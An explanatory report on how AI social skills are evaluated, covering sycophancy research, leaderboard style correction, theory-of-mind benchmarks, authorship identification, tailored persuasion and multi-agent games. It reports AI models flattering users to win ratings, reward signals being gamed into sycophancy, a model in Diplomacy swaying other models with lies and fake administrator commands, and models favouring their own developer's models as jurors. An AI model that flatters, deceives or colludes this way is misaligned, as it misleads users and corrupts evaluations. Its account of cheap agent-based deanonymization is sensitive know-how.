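OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics were good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

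This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward to confirm it. Lambert finds it plausible because training with several rewards tends to optimize the one that is easiest to raise. He blames a mistake in training and evaluation, whereas many people he knows in the field thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose to keep users engaged.

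Much of the evidence shows that people misjudge persuasion, but the testers' unease is some evidence in favour of human intuition. Still, noticing that a model sounds odd is probably easier than predicting how much it will persuade someone. It would also help to know how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out fine.

### Later system cards

OpenAI later published a sycophancy test in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores, some of the improvement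 may come from the models learning to avoid what that grader penalizes.

The cards that followed are less informative about flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has no sycophancy score but adds tests of how the models handle signs of mental illness and emotional reliance. Sycophancy doesn't appear in the safety headings of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) or in the headings of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's default models. The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover emotional reliance and deceiving users, but not sycophancy as such.

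OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. But published results on emotional reliance are a poor substitute for results on sycophancy, because a chatbot could praise a ruinous business plan to a user who talks to it once a month and has no emotional attachment to it.

### What users reward

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rate flattering answers more highly. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

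The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI answer that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which was instructed either to justify their behaviour or to condemn it. The table shows how participants' average responses to the approving AI differed from those to the disapproving one.

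| Response | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of having been in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

An evaluator who saw only the last three rows would conclude that the approving AI was better. Participants didn't seem to notice the bias, since they described the two versions as objective or fair about equally often.

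The difference in quality ratings would matter on a leaderboard. In the second experiment, the approving AI's ratings averaged 0.46 points higher than the disapproving AI's on the 7-point scale, and the margin of error that Cheng and colleagues report suggests that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the approving AI would exceed one of the disapproving AI about 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 64 Elo points. This conversion is rough because each participant talked with only one AI, whereas arena voters see two answers side by side and might notice the flattery.

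It probably also overstates the reward for flattery. The disapproving AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is much harsher than ordinary honest advice. A balanced adviser might have earned ratings close to the flatterer's. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the approval.

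*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a fairer comparison, between four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, the "baseline" version had no special instructions, and the other two had milder or stronger instructions to agree and validate. Naveed and Fain tested all four on standard benchmarks. They also had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rate it from 1 to 5.

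| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Respect, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

The four versions had about the same knowledge but differed in how accurate they stayed when a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer (the "accuracy under pressure" column). The most accurate version received the lowest ratings for satisfaction and respect. Its users also lost confidence in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. This loss of confidence may have been a reasonable response to good counterarguments.

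However, adding flattery to the baseline version did not raise its ratings. Perhaps the model's ordinary training had already given it most of the benefit of flattery, since it agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks where 50% would be neutral. Ratings are a poor warning sign, because an evaluator looking at satisfaction could not have distinguished a model that ended up with 60% of its answers right under pressure from one that ended up with 9%.

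Naveed and Fain point out two limits of their comparison. They measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so users had no clear errors to mark down. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

### The flattery people like

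Tone and agreement may affect ratings differently, and Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, give some evidence that they do. The researchers wanted a way to measure sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer. They started with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour and, over three surveys with 877 people, reduced them to eight that fall into three groups:

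- Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning it.
- Obsequiousness means excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- Excitement means enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the last two surveys, people read someone else's conversation with a chatbot whose level of sycophancy the researchers had varied. They then scored the chatbot's behaviour and gave their opinion of it. The table shows the correlations, with the second survey's figure first.

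| Opinion of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Intention to use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |

People in these surveys liked excitement and disliked obsequiousness, which may help explain why the GPT-4o update did well in tests and then provoked a backlash. Enthusiastic replies may be pleasant at first but start to seem obsequious after a week. This is a guess, because each person read only one conversation.

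Whether excitement counts as flattery is debatable. The sycophantic chatbot scored far higher than the other one on agreement and obsequiousness but only moderately higher on excitement, and good teachers are enthusiastic too. Excitement and uncritical agreement were both associated with perceived empathy, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may be part of what makes it sycophantic. They cite a 2025 study in which training models to be warmer made them substantially more sycophantic, especially towards users who expressed vulnerability.

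These readers did not reward uncritical agreement, but the people who discussed their own conflicts with Cheng's chatbot preferred the version that approved of them. One difference is whose opinions the AI endorsed. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and judges the answers. The same person always does both on Chatbot Arena and when using the thumbs-up button.

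### Correcting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena's operators have tried to remove the effect of style from their scores. Li and colleagues add terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P = σ(β_A − β_B + γz),

where z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) set against one of 500 gives z = 0.02, but 40 set against 20 gives 0.33. The computer estimates γ along with the strengths, so a model that wins mainly by writing more loses its advantage in the corrected score.

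Correcting the ratings for length, headings, bold text and lists moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B substantially. The correction for length had the largest effect.

Arena, as the platform is now called, later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to its style correction. Another AI model sorts tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to about 100 Elo points. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask the chatbot to make fun of them. After the correction for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

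The Llama 4 version had already caused an argument. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests, promised to add the publicly downloadable version, and changed their rules. A high score for a specially adapted version is evidence of what voters like, but people who download the public version get a different model.

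A correction can remove only the effects of the features it measures. The instructions for judging tone tell the AI to classify style and emotional expression, and to count a calm, factual manner as neutral. Suppose the man with the café plan is told, "Your projections are realistic and the timing is good", when neither is true. This answer is seriously sycophantic, but its tone is neutral and it has no emojis or extra length. If it wins 57% of contests, the correction leaves all 49 points in the model's rating. The correction would also miss the invented evidence that Wen's model produced, unless that evidence made the answers longer.

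The correction can also remove too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may be long because it works through the reasoning, which also makes it better, and Arena makes a similar point about positive tone. Length and tone weren't randomly assigned, so the estimate of γ may include some of the effect of real quality.

### Separating kindness from false agreement

A defender of user ratings could reply that pleasing people is part of the job. A frightened patient may take in more from a gentle explanation, and an encouraged beginner may finish the course. Users are often the best judges of whether an answer met their needs. A leaderboard that stripped out everything pleasant would rank a brusque model above a considerate one with the same knowledge, though most people would reasonably choose the considerate one.

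In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant and revised their drafts. The final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so the more agreeable assistant is arguably the better product. But the emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, which most people can write without much help, and another AI graded them. That argument is also much weaker when the user is wrong, because then the agreeable answer leaves her with a false belief or a worse plan.

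So an evaluator needs to vary warmth and agreement separately. Cheng and colleagues did this with the imagined conflicts, where people read each answer in either a machine-like style or the tone of a close friend. The friendly tone did not affect how people judged the dispute, though it had modest effects on their trust in the AI's morals and their willingness to use it again. But these people had no task with a right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether agreement led to worse results. To find that out, an evaluator could give people a task that contains a common mistake, such as a household budget that leaves out tax, and wait until they make it. The AI would then respond in one of four randomly chosen ways. Afterwards people would rate the AI and submit a final budget. The results might look like these invented ones:

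| AI's response to the mistake | Average rating (1–7) | Correct final budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, corrects it | 4.6 | 70% |
| Warm, corrects it | 5.3 | 72% |
| Plain, agrees with it | 5.0 | 25% |
| Warm, agrees with it | 5.7 | 24% |

Here warmth adds 0.7 to the rating and does no harm, so a ranking should keep that effect. It should remove the 0.4 added by agreeing with the mistake, because that agreement ruins most of the budgets. If ratings vary as much as they did in Cheng's second experiment, a study would need about 385 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. Paying them £12 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost about £1,150.

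An arena could do something similar with its existing voters by occasionally showing them the correct answer after they vote and asking them to vote again. If a model lost many votes the second time, it would have won them with convincing errors. The arena could also follow Schulman's point and ask a stranger to judge the same two answers. If a model won 57% of votes from the people who asked the questions but only 51% from strangers, flattery might explain the difference, though the strangers would also know less about what the questioner needed.

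Questions without a correct answer, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, need another approach. Naveed and Fain gave each version of their model both sides of 1,591 disputes, in separate conversations. The objective version told both people they were not at fault in 19% of disputes, the baseline in 25%, and the strongly sycophantic version in 63%. Sometimes neither person is to blame, so the right figure isn't zero. But a model that clears both sides far more often than other models is probably telling people what they want to hear. Evaluators can check for this without asking anyone whether they liked the answer.

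## Tests of reading people

Evaluators can often use an answer key to test how well a model reads people, but reading people consists of three abilities that don't always go together. The first is answering questions about what a character in a story believes or feels, and the standard tests measure only this one. The second is inferring facts about a real person from her writing. The third is using either of these abilities in a live conversation, for instance by choosing an argument that suits the other person.

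### Questions about characters

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief story. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it. Someone who thinks only about where the marble is will say the box.

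Questions about emotions can have a similar format. In an invented example, Priya has spent a month preparing a talk, but an hour before it starts, her manager gives it to a colleague without explaining why. Is she most likely to feel relief, guilt, resentment or pride? The expected answer is resentment. A model could do well on such questions by knowing how people usually feel, even if it couldn't recognise an exception, such as someone who dreads public speaking and is relieved.

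Models do very well on tests of emotional intelligence and of reasoning about what other people believe and intend. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. The best models in *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) outscored even the strongest group of people on stories about misunderstandings, white lies, double bluffs and persuasion. On false-belief questions, adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look there. GPT-5 avoided this mistake in an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

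### Familiar stories and hidden shortcuts

The story of Sally and Anne has been in print since 1985. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the objection that models' training data often includes the standard tests and their answers, so a model may just remember the answer, the basket. When researchers wrote balanced questions that could not have been in the training data, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance.

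New questions can also be easier than they look. Evaluators make false-belief questions harder by nesting them, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, point out that counting the names in a question doesn't show how much reasoning it needs. They count events instead:

r = number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, s_k.

Here k is the number of people whose beliefs the question mentions. The event s₁ determines what the first person believes, s₂ determines what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on.

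Suppose Amy and Ben see Dan put a cake in the fridge. Ben leaves, and Amy sees Dan move the cake to a cupboard. The move determines where Amy thinks the cake is, and Dan putting it in the fridge determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is, so r = 2. If Ben had stayed and watched with Amy, the move would determine both, and r would be 1. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" would still mention two people's beliefs, but anyone who knew where the cake was could answer it.

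You et al. checked the hardest questions in three well-known benchmarks. They found that 36.2% of these questions in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM needed a separate event for every person. In 85% of Hi-ToM's hardest questions, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's actual location.

The team then wrote 1,000 questions without this weakness. The table shows the percentage that four recent models got right.

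| Model | One person's belief | Four nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 14.5 |
| Average | 73.5 | 20.0 |

People struggled too, getting only 6.7% of the questions with four nested beliefs right in a small pilot, although they had to answer without rereading the stories. People manage ordinary social life without this skill, so a low score here is poor evidence that a model is socially inept. The audit of older benchmarks is more informative, because it shows that a model may need very little "higher-order" theory of mind to score well on tests of it.

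FANToM is a more lifelike test, in which people join and leave a conversation and the model must track who heard what. To pass a scenario, it must answer every form of the question correctly. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a blog post about a rerun of a fifth of the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 passed 67.4% of scenarios, compared with 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5% for people. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the benchmark. In one scenario, Collin greets Nina as "Elena", and the model concluded that he thinks Nina heard a story he had told Elena. The answer key marks this wrong, though it is arguably the better reading of what Collin believes.

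### From answering to acting

A person who can say what someone believes can usually act on it, but this may not be true of a model. In rock-paper-scissors, a model might correctly predict that its opponent will play rock again and still fail to play paper. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they don't directly test whether a model adapts to a new partner.

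*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six models answered questions about characters' beliefs with how well they could influence those beliefs. The models had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to achieve goals such as making one character believe that an object was in the wrong room. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding at a false-belief task were about an eighth of its odds of answering the matching questions correctly. With that difference, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would succeed at only 33% of the tasks. But GPT-5 did about equally well at the questions and the tasks. It succeeded in roughly 80% of all tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, so the gap may be closing as models improve.

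Answering questions about characters who move between rooms is still very different from talking to someone. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether better scores on story questions lead to better conversations. They took GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and applied techniques that raise theory-of-mind scores. Some were instructions, such as to consider the other person's perspective, and others involved further training.

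In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, coding and editing, no technique produced a significant overall improvement. In simulated counselling, the best techniques raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama's results were mixed, and further training lowered its ratings for ethical conduct. Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to discuss a problem such as a job crisis and rank replies from different versions of one model. People did not reliably prefer the versions with better test scores. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement between their rankings was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama.

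This is good evidence that raising a model's score doesn't necessarily make it noticeably better to talk to. It is weaker evidence about the tests in general, because a technique could raise scores by teaching a model the format of the questions, while a stronger model could do well by understanding people. Both models were also old by 2026.

### Inferring facts about a real person

Story tests don't measure what a model can learn about the person typing. Researchers who study this often begin with personality, comparing a model's guesses with people's answers to a questionnaire about themselves. Early correlations were modest; *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read Facebook posts and reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which here is about 10%.

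Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got better results from video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. The models' scores agreed with people's descriptions of themselves about as well as other people's judgements typically do, or better. In its press release, *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan says that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends. Further down, it says that the study did not test AI against friends or family, so the comparison must rest on figures from other research.

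How well a model infers personality depends heavily on the method used. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used interviews with 518 people. GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, produced weak and inconsistent results. After training on some of the interviews, GPT-4.1 mini reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness, which accounts for about half the variation. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising which group a person belonged to. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters and patients with multiple sclerosis, and if average conscientiousness differed between groups, the model could have used a person's group to guess their score.

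A guess about who wrote a text can be checked against a definite right answer. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text. The main material was 15,136 unpublished reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers, of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing to compare. According to a Chinese news report by 一水 (2026), *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. Someone guessing at random from the list of reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time.

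GPT-6 Sol had easily beaten Opus 5.5 on questions about characters' nested beliefs, yet GPT-6.1 Sol identified fewer than half as many reviewers as Opus. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been less willing to name people. If not, the result suggests that answering questions about characters and recognising real people are quite separate abilities.

一水 reports that Fable did about as well on 398 private reviews from other conferences, identifying the reviewer in 56% of cases. But *Frontier models need only one text* found that a model's familiarity with the writer predicted its accuracy. Reviewers are published academics, and a review reveals their specialism as well as their style. Mills reports in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that models could not identify the author, who had kept a blog for over ten years.

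A model with web access can also identify people from facts about them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names and links, and gave an AI agent a summary of details such as each user's career and interests. The agent identified 226 people (67%) correctly, named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise mostly gave no answer, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than most. They also think a skilled investigator could use the same clues, so the main change is that the search has become cheap.

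### What a model doesn't volunteer

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it. Claude named her even though she had logged out, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026). Stevens repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). When he asked Claude in a separate chat what it knew about its user, it answered that it knew nothing, which was reasonable because it had none of his writing. When he supplied some and asked for a guess, it reliably named him.

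Researchers in both tests had to ask the model what it could infer about a writer. In ordinary use, a user might paste in a complaint to her landlord and ask for help with the wording. A good assistant improves the wording and has no reason to add that she sounds like a nurse in her fifties who grew up in Scotland. Most users would find that unsettling. Developers also train chat models to avoid wild guesses, which may make them less willing to speculate about people. So an evaluator could read thousands of helpful transcripts and see no sign that the model can infer such details.

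Asking a model directly would show whether it can infer something, but not whether it uses the inference when nobody asks. Researchers could test this by writing pairs of letters that differ only in subtle clues to the writer's age, then making the same request for advice about each. If the advice differed consistently within pairs, the model would be using the clues, even if it never mentioned age.

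### Does tailoring work?

Knowing about someone helps a persuader only if tailoring the message helps, and the evidence on this conflicts. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, but in their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found only small gains from personalisation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reviews other studies with similarly mixed results. For example, political messages written for a reader's demographic and political profile did no better than untargeted ones, but people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality.

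Studies probably disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives. Suppose a general message moves people by 5 points, a message matched to their personality by 6, and one written for the opposite personality by 3. The matched message beats the general one by 1 point and the mismatched one by 3, so two studies could report very different gains from the same tailored message. Some studies also rely on people's ratings of how persuasive an advert seems, which are a poor guide to which message works better.

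In a conversation, even the "untailored" AI can read what the person types. If a man says he opposes a new housing estate because of the traffic, any competent model will talk about traffic, so giving it his age and income beforehand may add little. A model writing a one-off message has no replies to work from, so a profile could make more difference there.

Personal details are also more relevant to some decisions than to others. A woman's age and income should affect which investment she chooses, but they have less bearing on whether an immigration policy is wise. Tailored advice about money might therefore change people's minds partly because it is better advice.

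Rahman and colleagues tested tailored persuasion on investment choices. They asked 240 Americans to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it connected its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, household and income. Separately, it matched its style to personality for half of all participants. The evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

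| | Not tailored to circumstances | Tailored to circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt the advice was tailored (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Rated quality of the answers (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |

People noticed the tailoring and said it had influenced them more, but it still swayed them. Their ratings of the AI's quality and trustworthiness hardly differed, so a developer relying on user ratings would have missed the effect. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their decisions.

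The result is less clear-cut than the jump from 35% to 59% makes it look. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and tailoring made no difference to these ratings. In both groups, they moved about 27 points towards the AI's favourite relative to its least favourite. The study also does not show that noticing the tailoring fails to protect people, because everyone who received tailored arguments was free to notice. To test that, the researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of them about the tailoring beforehand.

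### Overestimates and omissions

Story tests can overstate how well a model uses its understanding of people in conversation, because some questions are familiar to the model or can be answered with shortcuts, and better scores don't reliably lead to better conversation. The tests also don't measure how well a model can infer things about the user. A developer relying on them could therefore overestimate its model's sensitivity in conversation and fail to notice that it can identify some users by name.

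To measure directly how well a model reads people during a conversation, researchers could have it try to persuade two groups, sending each person the same number of messages of the same length. The model would see people's replies in one group and only their initial opinions in the other. The difference in persuasive effect would show how much the model gained by reading and responding to the replies. If it gained almost nothing, its persuasiveness would have to come mainly from its knowledge of the subject.

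## Tests of coalition-building and negotiation

A persuasion experiment can need only one conversation and one change of opinion, but coalition-building involves more people and takes longer. For example, a tenant who wants the lift repaired promises to help her ground-floor neighbours with their gate. They sign her list of demands, and two months later the landlord repairs the lift and the gate. Her promise may have persuaded the neighbours, but they may also have signed because she kept her word last year or because someone else had already persuaded them. The landlord might have been planning the repairs anyway. No single message caused the result, so an evaluator can't explain it by comparing people who got a message with people who didn't.

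The evaluator would also have to keep watching after the vote or the signing of an agreement, because someone who breaks promises may do well once and find no allies the next time. Most researchers have therefore turned to games, where promises, betrayals and votes fit into a few hours and there is a clear winner.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. Players negotiate before each turn, in public or in private, then reveal their orders at the same time, so nothing forces them to keep a promise.

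In 2022, Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy online against people at a human level. It combined a fairly small language model with a planning program and was trained on records of human play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication, although it had looked like a breakthrough in machine negotiation.

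Duffy and colleagues tested ordinary language models with no special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. They scored each game as

score = last year alive + supply centres + years to spare if it won.

Games stopped in 1925. France would score 1925 + 12 = 1937 if it survived until then with 12 centres, and 1925 + 18 + 5 = 1948 if it won in 1920 with 18 centres.

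Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. The other powers stayed friendlier to o3 even as its army grew, which looks like social skill. But o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the researchers switched off all messages and by only 0.65 with messages on, a lead that could easily be chance. If anything, then, messaging was worth 2.45 points less to o3 than to Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. However, their significance tests imply a margin of more than 5 points either way on the 2.45-point difference, so it may also be chance.

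Planning matters a great deal in Diplomacy. Devstral-Small's wins as France rose from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10 when researchers rewrote its instructions to make it attack more. In a version without messages, *DipLLM* (2025) reports a model that won 22.3% of its games against a pool of other agents, where equally good players would win about one in seven. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) therefore turns negotiation off at first to check whether a model can play at all.

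Duffy and colleagues also tested negotiation separately by replaying one moment at which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve relations. Mistral-Small, which played all the other powers, responded much better to lies and sincere apologies than to reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A command made to look as if it came from an administrator worked about as often as the most successful of these approaches and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. Few human players would fall for that, so a model can be very good at winning over other models with methods that would not work on people.

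### Werewolf and elimination games

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. Each night they kill a villager, and each day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote someone out. Werewolves have to deceive the villagers, who have to notice the deception. The seer, who can check one player's identity each night, has to convince the others without becoming the next victim. A single win rate would combine these skills, so *WereWolf-Plus* (2025) uses separate measures for each role.

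A model can also fail at Werewolf for reasons that have little to do with how it deals with other players. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) dropped two open models with over 70 billion parameters each because they couldn't handle the game's complexity. The study also ran no games against humans.

Elimination games copy the television programme *Survivor*. In the *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, models form alliances and vote one another out until two remain, and a jury of the eliminated players picks the winner. Unlike Diplomacy, the game rewards finalists who can win votes from players they may have helped to remove.

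Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, ran 999 games of this kind with 49 models. Seven anonymous players hold private talks, make a pitch to the whole group and vote, for five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose between the finalists. Murphy gives each model a skill λ, and its chance of winning a game is

P = λ ÷ (sum of all seven players' λ).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. Against six opponents with a skill of 1 each, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64 ÷ 11.64 ≈ 48% of games. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, about three times an equal share of one in seven.

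Murphy also found that jurors favoured their own developer's models. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other jurors to vote for a finalist from their own developer, and 15.7 points more likely when that developer was OpenAI. The players' names were hidden, so perhaps the jurors preferred writing that resembled their own. This bias may have helped GPT-5.5, but it can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over OpenAI's other models, which had the same advantage.

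### Explaining a 4–3 vote

Suppose nine models play an elimination game and model A beats model B in the final by 4 votes to 3. That vote would be weak support for a claim by A's developer that A is good at building alliances. If all seven jurors had tossed coins, A would still have had a 50% chance of winning, and the split would have been 4–3 one way or the other 55% of the time.

Bias among the jurors could also be enough to explain A's win. If A and two of the jurors come from OpenAI, and those two favour A by 15.7 points, A will win about 60% of finals against an equally good opponent. The jurors may also have been voting against B more than for A, for example because B had betrayed four of them earlier. An evaluator can test each of these explanations by changing one thing and rerunning the game.

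| Possible reason for A's win | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Luck | Repeat the game many times |
| A weak opponent | Replace B with stronger models |
| A lucky position | Replay from the same point with A and B in each other's seats |
| Biased jurors | Use jurors from other developers |
| Better planning | Keep A's votes and choice of allies, but silence its messages or let a weaker model write them |
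| Tricks that only work on models | Search the messages for fake commands, and repeat the game with people |

Running enough games is a lot of work by itself. An evaluator needs about 195 games to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from one of 50%, and each of the other rows needs its own set of games.

Letting a weaker model write A's messages is probably better than silencing A, because other players may distrust someone who never speaks. But it doesn't completely separate planning from social skill, since choosing the right ally requires both.

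### Warmth, dominance and price

Negotiation is easier to score than alliance-building because each side ends up with a price or a number of points. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran the biggest tournament, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). They asked 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the instructions or from chance.

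The agents haggled over a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They also negotiated a lease and a job offer, which cover several issues, so both sides can gain by conceding on the issues they care about less. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents earned more points for themselves and produced more for both sides together, mostly because they reached agreement more often. When they did reach a deal, they got a smaller share of it than colder agents. Suppose, for example, that every deal is worth 100 points. A warm agent that reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations and takes 48 points from each deal averages 38.4 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that reaches a deal in 60% and takes 56 points averages 33.6. Dominant agents got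 more points from the deals they made, but those deals created less value overall, and dominance had no significant effect on how often the agents agreed.

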